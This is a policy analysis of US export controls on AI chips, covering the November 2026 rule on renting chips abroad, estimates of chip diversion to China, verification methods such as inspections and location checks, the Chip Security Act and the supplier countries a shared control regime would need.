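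Reviewing sales separately also makes it easy to overlook the total. A licence for 75,000 chips to one company can look reasonable on its own, but a dozen such licences add up to 900,000 chips. Approving that many is a decision about the balance of computing power between two countries, which no official reviewing a single file is in a position to make. The volume cap was supposed to limit the total, but counting old sales made it too high to stop much.

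A group of states would do better to review few orders individually. Fixed limits could bar certain chips from a country and cap the total number it receives, while small orders from ordinary buyers could require only notification. Officials would then have perhaps a few hundred large or doubtful orders a year to examine properly. For those orders, a lack of objection should never count as approval, and the member that profits from the sale should need a second member's approval. The group should also publish every quarter how many chips companies requested, how many it approved and how many arrived.

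## How do the rules treat chips rented in other countries?

A Chinese company that wants to use 1,000 H100s in Malaysia can buy them, which has required a licence since 2023, or rent them from a Malaysian data centre. Until November 2026, American export controls did little to restrict renting.

### Why renting was not an export

In January 2009, BIS issued an opinion that supplying computing power through a grid or a cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it repeated this in 2014. A company exports hardware by shipping it abroad, and software by sending it abroad or letting someone there download it, but a customer who logs in to a distant machine receives neither. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS treated foreigners' remote use of software on American servers the same way, provided they couldn't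 download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

This makes less sense for AI than it did when cloud customers mostly ran websites and office software. A company that rents 10,000 chips for two months and then downloads the model it trained gets nearly everything it would have got from owning the chips for that time.

The 2023 headquarters test covered chips sold to Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries, but a Malaysian-owned company could buy chips and rent them to Chinese customers. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba. The chips were in a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, belonging to the Malaysian group YTL.

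Lawyers disagree about whether all such arrangements were legal. Wiley writes that export controls did not bar them before the new rule. But the headquarters test covers chips "for" a Chinese company, a word that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) repeated in its guidance of 31 May. That wording could cover chips that a Malaysian company orders only to fill a contract with Alibaba. Morrison Foerster calls the November rule's assertions about the legality of past deployments "significant but contestable".

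### The limit of 12 million TPP

The rule of 19 November 2026 controls the chips that a data centre rents out, but does not redefine renting as an export. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips are for a data centre abroad that will give companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is there, and indirect access through a middleman. Officials review applications case by case.

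The limit equals about 760 H100s, but newer equipment reaches it much sooner:

| Equipment | TPP of each | Most that fit under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Server with 8 H100s | about 126,000 | 94 |
| Blackwell Ultra chip | 60,000 | 200 |
| Rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips | 4.3 million | 2 |
| Rack of 72 Rubin chips | 10.1 or 14.4 million | 1 or none |

Nvidia advertises two 4-bit speeds for Rubin, its successor to Blackwell: 35,000 trillion operations per second for training models and 50,000 for running them. The higher speed appears to rely on a compression feature that saves some of the work. A data centre could rent one full rack to a Chinese customer without a licence only if BIS ignores this feature, as it does sparsity.

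A customer with 760 H100s, just below the limit, could still train a useful model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in less than two months, and the same run would have taken about five months on 760 H100s. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take those 760 chips more than ten years at 40 per cent of their 16-bit speed. The limit therefore keeps Chinese companies from renting enough chips at one site for the largest runs, at least for now. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, by late 2028 the same 760 chips could match the result of that ten-year run in about three and a half months.

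A data centre probably has to add together the computing power that its Chinese customers rent. If a game studio and a bank from Shenzhen each rent 400 H100s, neither reaches the limit alone, but together they exceed it. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to access for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in another, but the limit applies to "aggregate" TPP, which suggests a single total.

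### Linked sites and later changes

The rule also adds up computing power across "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's chips over several of its own linked buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator that rents a Chinese company 500 H100s in Johor and 500 in Jakarta needs a licence if the two sites are linked.

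Most large cloud companies routinely copy data and move work between sites, so many of them may have to count across a region or the whole world. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. This would make the count easier, but operators would lose some of the savings from sharing machines.

The rule also covers changes in use after delivery. For example, a data centre might import 2,000 H100s for Malaysian banks and then offer them to ByteDance when the banks cancel. The chips stay where they are, but the new use counts as a transfer within Malaysia, so the owner or operator needs a licence first. Without this provision, a data centre could avoid the licence requirement by ordering chips for a harmless customer and switching customers after delivery.

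Building the chips into a foreign-made machine doesn't avoid the new rule either. A $1 million foreign-made machine containing $200,000 of controlled American chips would normally fall outside American rules in most destinations, because the chips make up less than 25 per cent of its value. Under the new rule, the seller can't use this allowance if it knows that the machine is for a data centre that will exceed the limit for Chinese customers.

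### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media company shows next. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these systems do not pose the same national security threat. Generative AI is not exempt, according to Radar Digital's *US restricts remote access to AI chips and data centers* (2026).

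The exemption matters for companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, whose businesses depend on recommendation systems. But a cluster that ranks videos can train a language model at other times, and the data centre's operator would have to monitor the customer's work quite closely to notice.

The boundary between the two kinds of system is also becoming less clear. Companies including Meta have built recommenders that predict a user's next action much as a language model predicts the next token, and they call these systems generative. A definition based on output would work better than one based on design. It would classify a system as a recommender if it can only rank existing items, but not if it can write text or code.

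### Deadlines

The rule is "interim final", which means that the agency puts it into force first and takes comments afterwards. It took effect on the day BIS published it, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that this lets the Commerce Department bypass much of the normal process.

Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. A pending application is not enough after that date. The deadline is very tight because a fully disputed application can take 90 days, even without pauses or a backlog.

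Operators that miss the deadline may "face future export restrictions". BIS may have chosen this unusual penalty because the original sales were often legal and nothing has been exported since. It is still a strong threat to a company that expects to replace its chips every few years.

### Licences for five countries

The rule's second part requires a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Sales to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller files reports, which are monthly according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The exemption does not extend to the limit on Chinese customers, so the two parts combine like this:

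| Data centre | Customer | Licence needed for the chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned, in Johor | Local hospital, 8 H100s | Yes, because of the country |
| American-owned, in Johor | Malaysian banks, 5,000 H100s | No, but the seller must report |
| American-owned, in Johor | Chinese company, 1,000 H100s | Yes, because of the customer |
| Mexican-owned, in Mexico | Chinese company, 700 H100s | No |
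| Mexican-owned, in Mexico | Chinese company, 1,000 H100s | Yes, because of the customer |

A hospital in Johor needs permission to buy eight chips, while a Chinese company can rent 700 in Mexico without permission. The rules for buying and renting address different risks. A buyer in Johor could smuggle the chips to China, but a customer who rents chips in Mexico never takes possession of them.

BIS chose the five countries because of a higher risk of diversion, but Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence. The complaint is fair, because a government that wants to get off the list needs to know why its country is on it. The best-known cases involve Malaysia and Singapore, the home of Megaspeed, a company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips.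 It is harder to explain why Brazil is on the list.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the American system. This gives their governments a reason to police data centres, even if their laws do not forbid renting chips to Chinese companies.

### A customer with two providers

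Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from one provider in Johor and 700 from an unrelated provider in Bangkok. It has access to

2 × 700 × 15,800 ≈ 22 million TPP,

almost twice the limit, but each provider is below it. Unless the two data centres count as linked, neither needs a licence because of this customer, and with ten providers the company could have 7,000 H100s.

A customer that rents chips at two sites to run a model can send each user to whichever site is free, and the sites never need to exchange data. Training one model across both sites is harder because the chips have to combine their corrections to the model. Researchers at Google DeepMind have published a method, DiLoCo, that makes this exchange about 500 times less frequent. A customer using such a method might make the sites "linked", but the providers probably wouldn't know, and the rule depends on what they know.

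BIS could close this gap by counting all the computing power that a customer and its parent company rent across all providers. The Diffusion Rule similarly totaled small purchases for each parent company. But providers can't see each other's contracts, so they would have to report large customers to a government that could add up the figures.

### A customer renting in the United States

The same Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Texas without triggering the November rule. An American company that sells chips to a data centre in Texas isn't exporting them, and a change of customer there isn't a transfer within a foreign country. Other laws forbid Americans from knowingly supporting certain weapons programmes, but they don't generally limit how much computing power a Chinese company can rent.

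The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the rule by the danger that Chinese companies will train and run advanced models for military and intelligence purposes. That reasoning applies equally to American data centres, because a model trained in Texas is as useful for those purposes as one trained in Johor. The argument for treating American data centres more leniently is that their chips are harder to smuggle, and that American courts can order a provider to hand over its records or cut off a customer.

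The Diffusion Rule dealt with this inconsistency for some services. It allowed validated data centres to sell access to AI models and to rent out chips for running models, according to the conditions reproduced by CustomsMobile. It would prohibit those services only if the United States put equivalent restrictions on computers at home.

### A customer that buys model access by the word

Many companies send text to somebody else's model and pay for each token it reads or writes, rather than renting chips. For a data centre in Singapore that sells such a service to thousands of Chinese companies, it matters a great deal whether this counts as "indirect" access to computing power.

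The limit is hard to apply because it measures the capacity of chips, while this customer buys output. If an H100 generated 2,000 tokens per second (an illustrative figure, since the real rate varies widely with the model), 760 of them would generate about 1.5 million per second, or 130 billion a day. Few customers would buy that much individually, but a provider's Chinese customers together might.

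BIS wants to restrict computing power used for "training or running" advanced models, which suggests that selling tokens could count. But customers who buy tokens share the chips with others and can't choose what program runs on them. They can't train their own models on them, although they can use the answers they buy as training data elsewhere. It seems reasonable to exclude ordinary shared services but include a cluster reserved for one Chinese customer, even if the provider bills by the token. Otherwise a provider could avoid the limit by switching to per-token billing.

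### Early effects and objections

Malaysia has the most to lose among the five countries. Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026) reports that it attracted RM123.5 billion (roughly US$30 billion) in data-centre and cloud investments in the first nine months of 2026. According to The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026), the risk is likely to be greatest for projects that depend on Chinese demand, in an industry already facing questions about financing and returns.

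Investors reacted immediately. Radar Digital, citing Reuters, reports that on 17 November shares in the Malaysian infrastructure companies MN Holdings and Critical Holdings fell by about 20 per cent and shares in YTL Power by almost 10 per cent. These falls reflect investors' expectations, and it is too early to know how many customers the data centres will lose.

Some of the trouble began before the rule. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported on 13 November that banks had halted about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres. Lenders may have been anticipating new controls, but they were also worried about a smuggling investigation, so the halt can't be attributed entirely to the rule.

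Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centres should comply with the US rule (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The rule took effect the next day. He also asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how the rule treats data-centre services to third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). Malaysia planned to notify 117 approved projects once it had official word of the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). Singapore was also consulting companies and seeking clarification (Radar Digital).

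Many data centre operators provide only a building, power and cooling, while their tenants own the chips and find their own customers. An operator can count a tenant's servers but may have no right to see who uses them. Operators will need new contracts that require tenants to disclose their large customers, but a Chinese tenant's existing contract may have years to run.

Trade lawyers have focused on the limit. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the method for adding up linked sites key issues for companies to raise in their comments. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations remarked on the rule's unusual origin, telling Stan that they had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

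### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, sponsored by Representative Michael Lawler, would take a more direct approach by letting BIS license remote access under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as it does exports, re-exports and transfers. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The three chip measures reported in the House's defence bill of December 2026 do not include it.

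With that power, BIS could regulate the service itself instead of the chips behind it. It could require a licence for a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas, or for one that splits its order between two providers. The bill would leave BIS to write the rule, choose a limit and decide how to treat customers who buy tokens. A broad definition could extend export licensing to millions of ordinary users of AI services.

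## How can authorities find out where the chips went?

When a Malaysian company gets a licence for 1,000 H100s, the licence file records where it promised to put them. If 400 are in Shenzhen a year later, all 1,000 still count against Malaysia's quota, and the company keeps its good standing until someone checks in person. Customer checks before the sale can't catch this, because a buyer can be honest when it orders and sell the chips later.

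Under American rules, diversion can include re-exporting chips to China without a licence, transferring them to a barred user in the same country, or obtaining them by lying about who will use them. Renting chips abroad to a Chinese company is a separate matter and was mostly lawful until November 2026.

### How many chips have reached China?

Faisal reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China. The number of smuggled computers is much less certain.

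Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electrical power have ended up in China. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, allow about one kilowatt per H100, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.5 million H100s. Servers with Nvidia's newer B200 draw about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, so the same power would run about 830,000 B200s.

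The evidence that outsiders can check comes from trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports shipping to China. Most of the gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them. If a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, China counts it as an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia. The gap therefore shows that servers reach China indirectly, which is legal for ordinary servers.

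To pick out the AI servers, Nanos and colleagues divided the value of the trade by the number of units. The Malaysian and Indonesian figures imply $350,000 to $450,000 each, roughly the price of a server with eight advanced AI chips. They put the total at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per server, that is

11,000,000,000 ÷ 400,000 × 8 = 220,000 chips,

which would draw about 0.4 gigawatts. The public statistics thus support roughly a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest could have arrived in earlier years or by other routes (SemiAnalysis thinks the United States is the largest source of re-exports), but that part depends on private data.

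Even the $11 billion is uncertain, because the customs code also covers general-purpose servers, and a cabinet of those declared as one unit would look as expensive as an AI server. Licensed H200s are unlikely to explain the figure, though, because they have to be shipped from the United States.

In June 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for CNAS that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They relied on press reports and other public evidence, so their estimate depends heavily on how many unreported cases they assume.

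Another approach is to count the world's chips by owner, as Epoch AI has done. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. These figures put an upper limit on possible diversion but don't measure it, because ownership alone doesn't show whether a chip arrived lawfully.

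| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Approximate chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Smuggled AI chips | 2024 | 140,000 (median) |
| Nanos and colleagues, trade statistics | Imports priced like AI servers | 2026 | 220,000 |
| Nanos and colleagues, total | Restricted Nvidia chips in China | Not stated | 830,000 to 1.5 million |
| Epoch AI | Chips with small or unknown owners worldwide | All years | 3.4 million |

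The estimates conflict less than they seem to, because the larger figures cover more years or more kinds of owner. Those for single years are within a factor of two of each other. Diversion plausibly runs to at least 100,000 chips a year, but any much more precise figure would rest on guesses about undetected cases.

### Megaspeed and the prosecutions

The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Commerce opened it in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal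 investigation. Commerce paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

All of this is still suspicion. EconoTimes knew of no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November 2026. Singapore's police found no offence, though they warned Huang and barred her from re-entering the country, and investigations continue (The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that US officials have also accused a former Megaspeed executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies.

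Press accounts also conflate two suspicions about Megaspeed. Commerce was looking into whether the company had diverted the chips themselves, which would be a crime. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes it as suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access, which by itself was probably legal at the time.

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that the company Hao Global and its owner had pleaded guilty in a Texas case to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At about $30,000 per chip, that is roughly 5,000 chips.

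Prosecutors have alleged much larger schemes. In March 2026 they charged three people with illegally moving American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that cites NBC. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice count seventeen defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration. These cases give at best a lower limit on the size of the trade, because nobody knows what share of smugglers investigators catch.

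### Inspecting the buyer

In an end-use check, officials visit the buyer and compare the machines with the export papers. A check proves that the chips were there on that day. The host government must consent to the check, and in Singapore local officials took part.

Inspectors don't have to look at every chip. Suppose a data centre should have 10,000 and 5 per cent of them are missing. If inspectors pick 60 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is

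1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

If only 1 per cent are missing, inspectors need a sample of about 300 for the same confidence. In either case, they must choose the sample themselves and arrive with little warning. Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, makes this point in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a critique of a pending American bill that calls for "periodic" audits. Periodic audits need not be random, and a buyer who knows the date can prepare.

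Data centre inspections can also show who uses the chips, which matters for the new limit on rentals to Chinese companies. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that cloud companies already record chip-hours, network traffic and power use for billing. Software trained on such data recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but that test took place in cooperative conditions. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work.

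### Reports and a registry

Officials need very few resources to collect regular reports from buyers. A signed report doesn't prove that its contents are true, but filing a false one is an offence that prosecutors can often prove more easily than smuggling. Reports are most credible when they come from a company that runs the data centre itself and has a lot to lose, such as Microsoft or Amazon.

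Nvidia is automating part of this. In late November 2026 it announced that "neocloud" customers outside the United States, meaning newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Faisal says the software can track processors for US government audits. Nvidia would be collecting evidence about its own customers, so a regulator would want to check a sample independently.

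A registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location from the factory until its destruction. It would not detect unreported moves, but customs officers who seized a chip in Hong Kong could use it to look up the chip's last lawful owner. It would also prevent two companies from both claiming the same chip in their reports. Ansari considers a registry practical because fewer than two dozen factories made chips more advanced than 14 nanometres in 2023. Enrolling new chips at those factories would be fairly easy, but finding the millions already sold would be much harder because some owners would have strong reasons not to report them.

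### Timing a signal

A chip can help prove its location by answering a message quickly. A trusted server, known as a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key installed during manufacture and sends it back. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a landmark in Singapore questions a chip that should be in Johor, just across the border, and gets an answer after 4 milliseconds. The signal had at most 2 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip is no more than

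2 × 200 = 400 kilometres away.

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. An answer from there would take at least

2 × 2,600 ÷ 200 = 26 milliseconds,

so the chip isn't in Shenzhen. A radio link can be faster than fibre, up to 300 kilometres per millisecond, but that only raises the limit from 400 to 600 kilometres.

A slow answer proves much less than a fast one, because a delay of 30 milliseconds could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one in Johor on a congested network. Checking chips close to China also requires nearby landmarks. Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to answer a landmark in the city within about a millisecond to show that it is not in China.

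Ansari cites an estimate by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne that the several dozen landmarks needed for the check would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The H100 already has a protected area that could run the software. But a chip that is switched off or disconnected can't respond, so a regulator would need to set a deadline after which a missing response leads to an inspection. A chip in Johor would also pass the check if a barred Chinese company were renting it.

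### Finding hidden data centres

Inspectors can only visit the sites they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory divide enforcing an international AI agreement into three tasks: preventing prohibited uses of monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. For each task, they ask at what facility size enforcement fails.

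Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips fails first. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. At 1,000 H100s the cooling looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. One program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. Four misses are weak evidence for a threshold, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis. They can't rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the owner deliberately hides the site.

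Electricity records have a similar weakness. Officials could examine each of the 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, which is too many to check individually.

Satellites are even less useful for export controls than for a worldwide agreement. China has many lawful data centres, and an image of the roof doesn't show whether the chips inside are Huawei's or smuggled Blackwells. This makes tracking new chips from the factory more important. Koopmanschap and Barten think this tracking would work today because so few companies make advanced chips and their memory. They also think that, with a complete system, authorities would only need to search for chips made before it began. They consider only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles.

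### How ready are the tools?

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The ratings most relevant to diversion are:

| Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Deployable now |
| Analysis of trade data | Deployable now |
| Chip registry | Near-term |
| Location checks in software | Near-term |
| Location checks in tamper-resistant hardware | Needs research |
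| Counting a chip's operations on the chip | Needs research |
| Disabling a chip remotely | Needs research; politically speculative |

The ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature. A government can start checking where chips are with tools that exist or need only engineering work, but checking what the chips compute, without trusting their owner, is much further away. Ansari estimates that the most important mechanisms for this will take six to eight years or more, including about four years for new chips to replace old ones.

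Ansari thinks tamper resistance doesn't have to be perfect. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but defeating it on thousands would be very expensive. It would be enough for tampering to leave traces that an inspector could find.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require some of these checks by law, as part of the House's pending defence bill. The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced that May, would have required location verification on every covered chip within 180 days. By July, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would also have allowed on-site audits and certifications by American companies. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025)).

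In June its sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department 210 days to report on possible mechanisms and a year to require one for AI chips sent abroad. The department could demand location checks in one region and accept audits in another. It could keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and require designers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. It could waive the requirements if they put American companies at a disadvantage against foreign rivals, but it would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

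The flexibility makes the act easier to comply with but may also make it much weaker. If Commerce accepted annual attestations from most buyers, the law would add little to the reports that many of them already file. The law could make large-scale diversion considerably harder if Commerce instead required location checks in South-East Asia and unannounced audits wherever a chip failed to respond.

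### Objections to tracking

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the act, says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, but its decision to require Fleet Intelligence suggests that some form of tracking is practical. Supporters of the act also have interests at stake, since the three companies that Sputnik names as backers, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, all develop location technology.

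Nvidia has publicly objected on security grounds, arguing in August 2025 that backdoors and kill switches in chips would give hackers a way in. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking chips.

The usual reply is that a location check only needs a signed answer to a message and gives nobody the power to stop the chip. The June text states that it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence or any physical change to the hardware. But the same passage weakens that assurance by leaving the department's other enforcement powers intact. A foreign buyer could reasonably ask for an explicit prohibition and for outside experts to inspect the software.

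The privacy objection applies more to the registry than to the signal. A signed answer shows roughly where a chip is, but nothing about the work it does. A list of every owner and location would reveal how much computing power each company and government has. Ansari cites warnings that such records could leak commercial secrets or help oppressive officials. Under the June text, Commerce must propose how the rules would work in countries with data privacy laws. It would be safer to let each country hold its own registry and give foreign inspectors only the entries they need for a particular check.

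### Staff and shipments

Somebody has to investigate the discrepancies that all these checks produce. BIS has roughly 150 criminal investigators and about a dozen export control officers posted abroad, and they cover every controlled good, from machine tools to toxic chemicals. In fiscal year 2023, BIS made about 1,500 end-use checks worldwide. Checking the chips at each of Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects four times a year would take 468 checks, almost a third of that total.

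The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the act would require ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would write the regulations, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. BIS approved 879,000 chips for China in six months, or about 88,000 for each of the ten employees. The $12 million would buy about thirty of the $400,000 servers in the trade statistics.

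With so few people, BIS would gain most from checks that show which sites need less inspection. If chips at 110 of the 117 Malaysian sites responded to their landmark servers on time, inspectors could make most of their visits to the other seven and visit a few of the 110 at random to deter cheating.

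## Which countries would have to join, and would they?

Malaysia's data centres run on chips that companies in a few other countries design and make. If the governments of those countries agreed on a common export control, they could enforce it even if most other countries did not join.

### Who makes an AI chip

| Step | Main companies | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States |
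| Making the processor | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands |
| Optics and lasers for those machines | Zeiss, Trumpf | Germany |
| Other chipmaking equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Light-sensitive chemicals | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | Japan |

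TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. Governments have managed to control less concentrated industries. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip have between one and three.

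Any one of the main supplier states could interrupt production of Nvidia's chips, because each controls a step the company needs. More of them would have to join to stop buyers from turning to other chipmakers. Outside China, only Samsung and Intel come close to TSMC in making advanced processors, so the United States, Taiwan and South Korea together cover processors, and they also cover memory. To keep China from equipping its own chip factories, the group would also need the Netherlands and Japan. Belfield names the same five countries.

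Germany is a possible sixth member, since Zeiss could in principle supply optics to a Chinese competitor of ASML. The EU's common control list would be the easiest way to bring Germany in.

Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates would not have to be founding members, because the five supplier countries could refuse to ship to them. Their help would still matter a great deal. For example, only Malaysian officials can search a warehouse in Johor or prosecute its owner. No group of suppliers could cut off the supply of chips that China already makes for itself.

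### How American law reaches a Taiwanese factory

The United States doesn't have to wait for the other four. Its foreign direct product rule can cover a chip that has never been on American soil. For an H100 on its way from Taiwan to Shenzhen, the exporter has to answer two questions:

1. Did the manufacturer use certain American technology or software, or a plant whose essential equipment comes from such technology?
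2. Does the rule cover this destination or buyer?

The shipment needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) because TSMC uses machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research, and Shenzhen is in China.

The rule's power became clear in 2020, when BIS extended it to chips for Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, then its second-largest customer, although Taiwan had not banned the sales. Losing American machines, parts and maintenance would have hurt TSMC far more than losing one customer.

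In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to certain foreign-made chipmaking equipment containing any amount of "U.S.-origin integrated circuits", and counted chips made with American machines as American. In CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston conclude that this definition covers effectively every chip in the world. A two-dollar controller chip could therefore bring a Korean machine worth millions under American law. BIS exempted Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries, but not South Korea, which could earn an exemption by adopting equivalent controls.

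Allies understandably resent this. A Korean company can obey every Korean law and still need US permission to sell a Korean machine, and the US can change the terms at any time. In June 2023, Wolf and Weinstein argued in *Authority for Plurilateral Controls and a Multilateral Export Control Regime Are Needed* that such rules eventually become ineffective and cause needless friction. Kevin Wolf ran the Commerce Department's export controls from 2010 to 2017.

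The rule also gives foreign companies a reason to stop buying American parts. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Hideki Tomoshige of CSIS warned of this soon after the October 2022 controls. They quoted ASML's chief executive at the time, who said Chinese customers could already find alternatives to some tools in Japan and Europe. The December 2024 version makes the rule much harder to avoid this way, but only by claiming US jurisdiction over nearly everything.

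### What allies can do under their own laws

A shared regime would work better if each member could enforce it without borrowing American law. CSIS compared the main suppliers' legal powers in early 2025:

| Government | Can control goods outside the international regimes | Can block named companies | Has country-wide controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands, Germany | Yes | Only through sanctions | No |
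| Japan | Yes | Only for weapons and some military uses | No |
| South Korea | Yes | Limited | No |
| Taiwan | Yes | Limited | Partly |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All the allies could put AI chips on a national list. The Netherlands extended its controls to more chipmaking equipment in June 2023, using an article of EU law on public security. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its controls the same year under a 1949 law. Allen and Goldston therefore conclude that a lack of legal powers can't fully explain why allies have done less than the United States. Political will and enforcement staff also matter.

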